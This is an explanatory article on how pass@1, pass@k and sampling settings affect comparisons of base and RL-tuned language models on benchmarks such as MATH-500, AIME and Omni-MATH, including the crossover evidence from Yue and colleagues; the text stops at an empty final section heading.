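# Pass@1, pass@k and sampling settings in comparisons of base and RL-tuned language models

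## Base models, RL-tuned models and the MATH-500 test

Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers is a standard way to make a language model better at mathematics and programming. Researchers usually judge the training by giving the model the same test before and after. They report either pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, or pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The two measures can rank the models differently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-tuned models scored higher than their starting models with one attempt per problem but lower with tens or hundreds. Most of the evidence on this disagreement comes from open-weight models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters.

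### How a language model writes a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes this loop as continuing until the program draws a special end-of-sequence token. In practice, the loop also stops if the text reaches the evaluator's length limit.

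The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Two runs on the same prompt can diverge at an early token and finish with different answers, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on another. For a fixed model, prompt and sampling setting, each problem has a success rate p, the probability that one sampled response is correct.

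A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good replies) or RL. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a mathematics problem with a solution or with another problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem with Codex, a model trained to predict code. They had to cut off its output at markers such as the start of a new function, because otherwise it would keep writing additional functions. Yue and colleagues saw base models produce unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contained no worked examples, though with enough samples the models also produced well-formatted, correct ones.

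### What RLVR changes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's token probabilities. In the setup that Yue and colleagues describe, the model generates responses to a training problem and a program checks each one, by comparing the final answer with an answer key for mathematics or by running tests for code. A correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct responses more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and the updated model generates the responses for the next round.

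Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem and three of them reach the right answer. The update makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight are wrong, there is no correct response to make more likely. The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a sound one. Some recipes also reward format, to encourage the model to separate its final answer from its working.

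The objective is the expected reward, averaged over training problems:

J(θ) = E_x [ E_y [ r(x, y) ] ]

Here θ is the model's parameters and r is the 0-or-1 reward. The inner average is the success rate p on problem x, so RLVR trains directly for pass@1 on its own training problems, under the sampling settings of the training run. One should therefore expect pass@1 to rise on a similar test. The objective does not include pass@k for large k.

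The term "RL-tuned model" means little without the name of the starting model. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families with versions trained directly with RL, a recipe known as zero RL. For code, one of their pairs started from an instruction-tuned model and another from a distilled model, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Papers often loosely call any of these starting points "base", but a distilled model already writes long worked solutions before RL begins, while a true base model may not.

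### MATH-500 and two other tests

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, counting one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colours. Each problem comes with a solution written in LaTeX that puts the final answer in a box command, here `\boxed{7}`, so a program can extract the answer and ignore everything before it.

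The 2021 models scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent on the MATH benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the scaling trend held, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40 percent on a sample of 20 problems, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90 percent.

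MATH-500 consists of 500 problems chosen at random from the 5,000 in the MATH test set. OpenAI researchers set them aside because other test problems had gone into PRM800K, a training set of feedback on individual solution steps. *When2Think* (2026), a paper on reasoning length, recounts this history and says the subset has the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the full test.

Leading models now score close to 100 percent on MATH-500. GPT-5 leads the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page with 99.4 percent. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) puts the five best models in its data between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, a spread of five problems, and concludes that the test no longer separates them. Its error estimate is cautious because it counts the 500 problems as only about 22 (the square root of 500), but the textbook formula supports the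 same conclusion. That formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.7 points on the gap between first and fifth, too large for a one-point lead to mean much. Developers seem to agree, since *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no published MATH-500 score for any of the four frontier models it surveyed in August 2026, although the Indian model Sarvam-105B had a reported score of 98.6.

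MATH-500 remains usable for models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation relative to the best models of the day, and a small base model scores low enough for a gain to show. The test's 500 problems also give a steadier average than a 30-problem contest, the answers are easy to grade, and years of earlier results are available for comparison. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) used MATH-500 on nine models of these sizes in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) is one of several recent papers that still include it.

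Akhtar and colleagues list contamination (test problems appearing in training data) as a known issue for MATH-500, which is unsurprising because its problems have been public since 2021. Several of the RL-tuned models that Yue and colleagues evaluated were also trained on MATH's own training problems, so their gains on MATH-500 may be limited to that familiar style of problem.

Two other tests recur in these comparisons. The Mathematical Association of America runs the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) in two versions a year. Each version has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so each year yields 30 problems. For code, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, along with their dates. To solve a problem, a program must pass hidden tests.

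### From responses to a score

Pass@1 is the average of the success rate p over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k independent responses to a problem is correct. The two can differ widely. Chen and colleagues reported that Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. They printed three example problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even on the last of these, 100 attempts have about a 40 percent chance of including a correct one.

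A high pass@k helps a user only if there is a way to pick out the correct response. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that has already seen the tests. A user without those tests could have 100 programs and not know which one works. Yue and colleagues accept this limitation and use pass@k to gauge which problems a model can solve at all, without claiming that it reflects everyday usefulness.

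Both measures depend on how the program draws tokens. Temperature divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities, so low values favour the most likely tokens and high values spread the choice more evenly. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), removes the unlikely tokens. At each step the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set. (The p in the name is this threshold, not the success rate.) If five candidate tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.85. After rescaling, the three probabilities are about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

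The case for cutting the tail is that small risks add up over a long response. If tokens that would ruin a solution had a combined probability of 1 percent at every step, a 500-token solution would include at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same response to a prompt every time, apart from numerical noise in the hardware. For each problem, a greedy score shows only whether that one response is correct, and does not estimate p. Greedy decoding is not useful for measuring pass@k either, because repeated attempts produce the same response.

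Before a mathematics response can be scored, a program called an answer extractor must find the final answer so that it can be compared with the key. Hendrycks and colleagues' extractor reads the contents of the `\boxed{}` command. Their grading rules treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignore spaces, make units optional, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) instead describes a program that searches MATH responses for the words "The final answer is", tidies what follows and uses SymPy, an algebra package, to test for equality. The SymPy check alone raised accuracy by around 1 percent. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) uses the same phrase on MATH-500 and instructs the model to end with it. The search would find no answer in a response that stopped at `\boxed{7}`. The search pattern, as printed in the paper, also ends at the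 first full stop, so on its own it would read an answer of 0.5 as 0.

### What the evaluator decides before there is a score

Anyone who compares a base model with an RL-tuned one has to settle at least these things first:

- the prompt, including any instruction about the answer's format and any worked examples;
- the opening tokens, if the evaluator supplies the first few words of the response and lets the model continue from there;
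- the sampling settings, meaning temperature and top-p, or greedy decoding;
- the token limit, because a response that runs out of room before its final answer normally counts as wrong;
- the answer extractor and its rules for treating two answers as equal;
- the number of samples per problem.

Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. They gave both models the same prompt and left out the worked examples that evaluators commonly include for base models, because they did not want the examples to affect the reasoning.

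There is no standard set of choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues tabulated the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of open reasoning models. Five of the RL-tuned ones look like this:

| Model | Starting model | Temperature | Top-p | Token limit | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 32 |
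| STILL-3-1.5B-preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B start from the same model and have almost the same token limit, but LIMR's score is an average over four samples per problem, while Oat-Zero-7B's comes from one greedy response. The difference between the two scores combines the effects of training and settings, which cannot be separated using the scores alone.

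The same problem arises within a single paper. Suppose a base model's reported accuracy on MATH-500 rises from 45 to 70 percent after RL. The base model may have reached the right answer in 60 percent of its responses but boxed it in only 45 percent, while the RL-tuned model reached it in 70 percent and always boxed it. In that case, 10 of the 25 points come from more right answers, and the other 15 are a format gain from putting right answers where the extractor looks. The 10 points could come from problems the base model never solved, or from problems it solved on one attempt in three and the RL-tuned model solves nearly every time.

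## Why pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite order

Suppose a test has two problems. The first model solves each problem half the time, while the second always solves one and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. With four tries per problem, the first model reaches 94 percent and the second stays at 50 percent, because extra tries don't help on a problem that a model always or never solves. Pass@k therefore depends on the spread of success rates across the test as well as their average, and RL can change both.

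### The two formulas

Let p_i be the success rate on problem i in a test of N problems. Pass@1 is the mean:

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ_i p_i

A single response to problem i fails with probability 1 − p_i, so k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success, and pass@k is the mean of those chances:

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

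At k = 1 the formulas agree. At larger k, here is what a single problem contributes:

| Success rate p | 1 try | 8 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With 64 tries, a problem that the model solves one time in twenty counts almost as much as one it nearly always solves, and solve rates of 0.5 and 0.95 give almost the same pass@64. When kp is far below 1, a problem contributes roughly kp to pass@k, as *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. This is why the top row grows by a factor of about 62 between one try and 64.

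The derivative with respect to p shows where a small improvement counts:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

A small increase in a problem's per-sample success rate p raises pass@1 by the same amount. It raises pass@64 by about 34 times that amount at p = 0.01, about 2.5 times at p = 0.05, and practically zero at p = 0.5. The two gains are equal near p = 0.064, and above that a small increase in p adds less to pass@64 than to pass@1.

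Because the slope falls as p rises, the function is concave. (Its second derivative, −k(k−1)(1−p)^(k−2), is never positive.) Jensen's inequality then applies: the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, use it to put a ceiling on pass@k:

pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

For k above 1, a model reaches the highest pass@k possible for its pass@1 only if it has the same success rate on every problem. If the rates move further apart while their mean stays the same, pass@k falls, as it did in the two-problem test.

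### A test with 100 problems

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model has a success rate of 0.5 on 50 of them and 0.05 on the other 50. After RL, the model has a success rate of 0.95 on 60 problems and 0 on the other 40.

| Tries per problem | Base model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 60.0% |

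With one try, the RL-tuned model scores more than twice as high as the base model. It still leads at five tries, but the base model is ahead at six and leads by 38 points at 64. Nearly all of the base model's gain after the sixth try comes from the 50 hard problems, on which its single-try accuracy is only 5 percent.

By Jensen's inequality, pass@k for a given average success rate is highest when the rate is the same on every problem. If both models had such uniform rates, pass@5 would be 80.0 percent for the base model and 98.5 percent for the RL-tuned model, and the RL-tuned model would be ahead at every k. Because their rates vary across problems, pass@5 is 20 points lower for the base model and 38 points lower for the RL-tuned model, which makes the two level.

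The RL-tuned model never regains the lead in this example. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, proves a limit on how often two pass@k curves can cross. The limit depends on the share of problems on which each model's success rate is at most u. The curves can cross no more often than the model with the larger share changes as u rises from 0 to 1. Here the RL-tuned model has the larger share for every u below 0.05 (40 percent against none), and the base model has the larger share from 0.05 up to 0.95. That is one change, so the curves cross at most once. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves the same bound and constructs cases with up to six crossings, so a lead at one large k does not guarantee a lead at every larger k.

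A crossover does not have to occur. If RL raises the success rate on every problem, the RL-tuned model has a higher pass@k at every k. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model that writes program specifications had a higher pass@k than its supervised starting model at every k tested up to 256.

### How RL could push success rates towards 0 and 1

The RL-tuned model in the invented example has no intermediate success rates left. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that a similar pattern, which they call polarisation, explains the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found. In their account, RLVR pushes the success rate on some problems towards 100% and, as a side effect, lowers it on others. This is their interpretation of the published curves, and they did not measure polarisation on those models.

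If an RL-tuned model leads its base model at k = 1 but trails it at large k, it must have a higher average success rate but also more problems below some low success rate. Accuracy histograms plotted by Yue and colleagues show this pattern. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, RL increased the number of problems with accuracy near 1, reduced the number around 0.1 and 0.2, and increased the number at exactly 0. The histograms do not track individual problems, so success rates on the hard problems might all have fallen, or some might have risen while others fell.

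Yang followed individual problems and found that RL can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that started at the same rate. One of the models was ProRL-1.5B, which its developers made by training the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RL. On each of two AIME 2024 problems, the distilled model was right in 14 of 128 responses. ProRL was right in 105 of 128 responses on one problem and in none on the other. Chance does not explain the split, because a problem with an unchanged success rate of 14 in 128 would give 128 straight failures less than once in a million runs. Across 20 comparisons of models and settings, Yang rejected the hypothesis that the starting success rate alone determines the later one.

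In Yang's data, the hard problems got easier on average, but the loss at large k came from a small group of problems. Of 1,060 competition problems, the distilled model solved 33 at least once in 128 tries that ProRL never solved, while ProRL solved 11 that the distilled model never did. More than 99 percent of the responses to problems lost in this way ended normally with a boxed answer, so the token limit did not cause the losses. A single wrong answer typically accounted for more than half of the responses to a problem, as if the model had settled on the wrong solution during training.

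Some of Yang's evidence for this small group is weaker than it looks. Removing the 33 problems turns ProRL's deficit at 128 tries into a lead, but this is bound to happen because the 33 are defined as the problems on which ProRL loses. Yang also reports that ProRL failed on every try at 44 percent of the 27 problems that the distilled model solved exactly once in 128 tries. But even if the true rate on those problems had stayed at 1 in 128, about 37 percent would have shown no success in a fresh batch. A better test uses the concavity directly. Yang fitted a statistical model to the counts, then gave all problems with the same starting rate their average rate after training, which removed the variation among them but kept the average gain. This turned ProRL's deficit of 2.1 points at 128 tries into a lead of 0.6. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, another RL-tuned model with the same starting point, the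 crossover moved from 23 tries to 51 but remained.

RLVR can lower the success rate on some problems even though it rewards only correct answers, partly because it works from small samples. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of responses to each training problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a group with no correct response contributes almost nothing. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that with groups of eight, 66 percent of groups contain no correct response when the success rate is 0.05, and 92 percent when it is 0.01. Zhou notes that an idealised version of the training, which averaged over every possible response, would raise every nonzero success rate. In practice, a rare solution can become even less likely before training has reinforced it often enough.

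It can fade because all problems share one set of parameters, and an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. *POPE* (2026) uses the term ray interference for competition during training between problems that already yield rewards and problems that do not yet. Liu's theory models this sharing as a choice among solution strategies. For example, a model might approach geometry problems with coordinates half the time and with a diagram the other half, where coordinates solve 70 of 100 problems and diagrams solve the other 30. Its success rate is 0.5 on every problem, so pass@1 is 50 percent and pass@10 is 99.9 percent. If training leads it to always use coordinates, pass@1 rises to 70 percent and pass@10 falls to 70 percent.

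Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any shift in strategy that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The base model must then overtake the RL-tuned model at large k if the base model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average results. If every problem had its own set of parameters, no success rate would fall. Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", which is more than the theorem supports. The theory assumes that RL doesn't change the chance that a given strategy solves a given problem, so it excludes the possibility that RL makes a model better at carrying out a strategy. Even under that assumption, the result fails if one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, since the model can then switch to it without lowering any success rate.

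### Three claims about an RL-tuned model

Discussions of these curves often run together three statements:

- **Better on average.** The RL-tuned model has a higher pass@1.
- **More problems within k tries.** It has a higher pass@k at some stated k.
- **Problems the base model cannot solve.** There is at least one problem on which the base model's success rate is 0 and the RL-tuned model's is not.

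In the 100-problem test, the RL-tuned model has a higher average success rate than the base model, but it solves more problems within k tries only when k is 5 or less. The base model's success rate is above 0 on every problem, so the RL-tuned model solves none that the base model cannot.

A model with a lower pass@k can still solve problems that the other model misses. In Yang's test, ProRL's pass@1 was 11 points higher than the distilled model's, but its pass@128 was 2 points lower. ProRL solved 11 problems that the distilled model had missed in all 128 tries, and missed three times as many that the distilled model had solved. Someone interested in new abilities would want to look at those 11 problems, which can't be identified from the pass@128 curve.

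No number of failed tries can show that the distilled model is unable to solve those 11 problems. If its success rate on a problem is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is above zero for every p below 1. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the rule of three: after n failures and no successes, the 95 percent upper limit on p is about 3/n. For 128 tries, the limit is about 0.023, or roughly one success in 43 tries.

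Differences between success rates below the limit can matter a good deal. Yang compares rates of 0.001 and 0.00001. With 256 tries, a problem with either rate will usually show no successes. With 4,096 tries, the chance of at least one success is 98 percent at the higher rate and 4 percent at the lower. In the 100-problem test, suppose the RL-tuned model's success rate on its 40 lost problems were 0.001 instead of 0. Its pass@64 would rise only from 60 to 62.5 percent, but its pass@4096 would be 99.3 percent.

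Without top-p or a similar cut-off, a language model's success rate on a problem is never exactly 0 if a correct response fits within the token limit, because every token has some probability at every step. Top-p can reduce the rate to 0 by removing a token that every correct solution needs, but that result depends on the sampling setting as well as the model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomically large number of random draws would produce a correct solution to any problem. They therefore count a problem as within a model's potential if at least one of a realistic number of samples, such as 128 or 1,024, is correct. This convention is sensible, but it can only show that a model did not solve a problem in that many tries, not that it cannot solve it.

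Wang and colleagues use a different convention and reach the opposite conclusion about RL. They count a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate on it is below about 0.023, and as feasible if the rate is at least 0.125, or one in eight. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, most of them already instruction-tuned, on single operations in artificial algebra systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the test problems with no success in 128 tries before RL, 22.6 percent became feasible, with an average success rate of about 0.60.

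Their explanation is that the chances of success at each step multiply. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, and the steps are independent, it completes five in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. Raising the step probability to 0.7 gives 0.7⁵, or 0.168. By their definition, the model has gained a new capability. But a model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 tries, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues the problem was probably already within its potential. Part of the disagreement over whether RL creates abilities is therefore about how high the success rate must be to count as an ability. The polarisation account does not describe these experiments well, because the RL-tuned models stayed ahead of their starting models across the sampled range. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single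 operations they had already mastered.

### When to use each measure

Pass@1 is the right measure for anyone who will use a model's first answer. Barakat and colleagues give practical reasons why this is still the usual case: time and money are limited, many prompts have no reliable checker, and even a system that can retry needs a dependable single answer to fall back on.

Pass@k measures a model's usefulness only if the user can check which answers are correct. In the 100-problem test, a user who has a way to check them, such as a formal proof checker, and can pay for 64 tries should prefer the base model.

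Pass@k can also be used to estimate how often RL will have a correct response to reinforce. In a GRPO run with groups of eight, the average chance that a group contains at least one correct response is the model's pass@8 on the training problems. For the base model in the example this is 67 percent, so a third of its groups would contain no correct response. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, interprets a low pass@1 combined with a high pass@k as a sign that the model can produce correct solutions but gives them too little probability. Larger groups would not help the RL-tuned model in the example, because its success rate on the remaining 40 problems is 0.

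### Pass@k as a training objective

If RLVR raises pass@1 at the expense of pass@k, one might train for pass@k instead. Yu argues against this, starting from the derivative above. For a single problem, the gradient of pass@k (the direction in which to change the parameters, and how strongly) is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

and ∇p is the gradient of pass@1. So training for pass@k pushes the parameters in the same direction as before and changes only the strength of the push.

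Yu argues that the multiplier works poorly when p is close to either 0 or 1. When p is close to 0, the multiplier is close to its maximum, k, but the training program has to estimate ∇p from samples, and if none of them is correct, the estimate is zero whatever the multiplier. When p is close to 1, the multiplier approaches 0, so there is little incentive to make a fairly reliable solution very reliable. As the model concentrates on one way of solving a problem and its success rate nears 1, the difference between pass@k and pass@1 also approaches 0, so the extra samples waste computing time. Yu would keep pass@k as a diagnostic and look for training methods that explicitly reward exploration.

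On a single problem, a change that improves pass@k also improves pass@1, but this can fail across a whole training set. With k = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 for a problem with a success rate of 0.05 and 0.06 for one with a rate of 0.5, so the harder problem gets about 90 times the weight. If the changes that help on hard problems hurt on the others, the weighted average can point away from the direction that improves pass@1. Barakat and colleagues prove that a single training step can then raise pass@k and lower pass@1. Pass@k is therefore a different objective from pass@1, and training on it is risky for a model whose users get one try.

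There is also a case for including pass@k in the objective without relying on any single k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from log p, the quantity that ordinary supervised training on correct answers would maximise. Its gradient is a weighted sum of all the pass@k gradients:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Standard RL keeps only the first term. The full sum multiplies ∇p by 1/p, which is 20 at a success rate of 0.05, 2 at 0.5 and still slightly above 1 at 0.95. This addresses Yu's complaint about problems that the model already solves reliably, but the trouble with unsolved problems remains because the sampling-based estimate of this gradient is also zero when every response in the group is wrong (*RL2ML*, 2026).

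## What happens when base and RL-tuned models are sampled hundreds of times

The best-known evidence for a crossover comes from an April 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, in which base models overtook their RL-tuned versions on every benchmark in the main comparison. The paper concludes that current RLVR does not give models new reasoning abilities. Later studies found the same crossover on some tasks, but on others the RL-tuned model still led after 1,024 samples.

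### The original comparison

Most of the RL-tuned mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied GRPO to LLaMA-3.1-8B and to Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It trained them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-tuned models with high AIME scores. The tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

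Both models in each pair used the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on the smaller AIME and AMC tests.

On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-tuned version at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the RL-tuned models Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them with more tries. Raising the RL-tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped it slightly, but it still trailed the base model.

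The same pattern appeared in code and in mathematics problems with images. One of the RL-tuned code models, Coder-R1, started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on 12,000 programming problems. The code results matter because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork, while a wrong derivation can still end in the right number. For mathematics, the researchers read a sample of the solutions to rarely solved problems and found at least one valid derivation for most of these problems.

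### How coverage changed during training

To compare algorithms under equal conditions, Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, with eight responses per problem in each group. They then tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. These are the results for GRPO, in percent:

| Model | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 |
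|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 34.5 | 96.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 74.4 | 97.2 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 75.4 | 96.0 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 76.3 | 95.4 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 training steps, pass@1 on MATH-500 had more than doubled, and pass@256 was a percentage point higher than the base model's. With longer training, pass@256 fell to 95.4 percent, or four fewer solved problems than the base model. MATH-500 is a poor test of new abilities at 256 tries per problem, because the base model left only 19 of the 500 problems unsolved.

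Omni-MATH is more informative because the base model left about 250 of the 821 test problems unsolved, so there was room for improvement. Pass@256 still fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. The later training helped mainly on the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on those problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points.

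All six RL algorithms produced a model with a higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model, at 96.4 to 97.4 percent. On Omni-MATH, three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model and the other three scored below it. These leads are too small to be evidence of new abilities, but the results show that RLVR can more than double pass@1 without a measurable loss of coverage (the share of problems solved at least once). The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" RL-tuned ones fits its plotted curves better than it fits this experiment.

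On the Omni-MATH test, every RL algorithm's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues treat this gap as room for better algorithms. A method could close it without solving any new problems if it made the model reliably solve, in one attempt, every problem the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

### Does wider coverage mean that RL adds no new ability?

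Even when the base model has a higher pass@256, the RL-tuned model may still solve some problems that the base model does not. To support the stronger claim that RL adds no new ability, Yue and colleagues compared the sets of problems each model solved, measured how likely the base model was to generate the RL-tuned model's responses, and contrasted RL with distillation.

The solved sets come close to supporting it. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RL-tuned version solved 19, all of them among the 23. For code, the paper lists results for LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450, of which the starting model solved 23 and Coder-R1 solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. In a NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues said that there are "very few" problems of this kind, which fits the lists. As the rule of three implies, the starting model might also solve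 the extra problem with more samples, and Coder-R1 might solve some of the four problems that only the starting model solved.

The likelihood argument uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a response y of L tokens to a prompt x, it is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/L) × Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and drew 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the RL-tuned one. They then measured the base model's perplexity on the responses, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Its perplexity on the RL-tuned model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own, so the RL-tuned model was writing the kind of text that the base model already tended to write. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model's distribution already contains the RL-tuned model's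 reasoning paths.

Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is also the wrong measure for this inference. It averages over all tokens, so a decisive but improbable step can have little effect on it. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on a single token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity is less than 1 percent higher than if that token were certain, but the base model would take that step only once in 10,000 attempts.

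*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers a more direct check by sampling the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on problems that RL appears to have fixed. On 29 GSM8K problems, greedy decoding was wrong before RL and right after it. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5 percent. For these problems, RL clearly made existing solutions more reliable. But GSM8K is an easy test, and a new ability would show up on problems the base model can't solve, rather than on ones it already solves about a quarter of the time.

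Yue and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the long solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had a higher pass@k at every k. This shows that training can raise the whole curve, so large-k tests do not automatically favour the base model. The comparison is weaker evidence about RL itself, because the distilled model had a strong teacher while the RL-tuned model learned only from its own attempts.

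*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training and RL more closely by applying each to the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same set of 103,000 mathematics problems. Supervised training on worked solutions kept or increased the number of problems solved in 256 tries on all six tests. RL with the DAPO algorithm reduced that number on four tests and increased it on two, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one try (40.8 percent against 36.0), but supervised training scored higher with 256 (66.9 percent against 55.2).

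*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the model needs outside structure, such as a curriculum, before rewards can help, because a group with no correct response gives RL nothing to reinforce. This is right for a single problem at a single step. Over a whole run, however, training on easier problems changes the same parameters that the model uses on harder ones. If that raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.0001 to 0.01, later groups will start to include correct responses. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, practice on single algebraic operations made longer chains feasible.

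The evidence in the original paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion that, with those recipes and tests, RL mostly raised success rates on problems the base model could already solve sometimes, and lost some of the rarer successes. In their talk, Yue and colleagues limited the claim to current open-source RLVR. They also reported that the claim held in a preliminary check of Magistral-medium, a larger model close to the frontier at the time.

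### Matching the same questions before and after training

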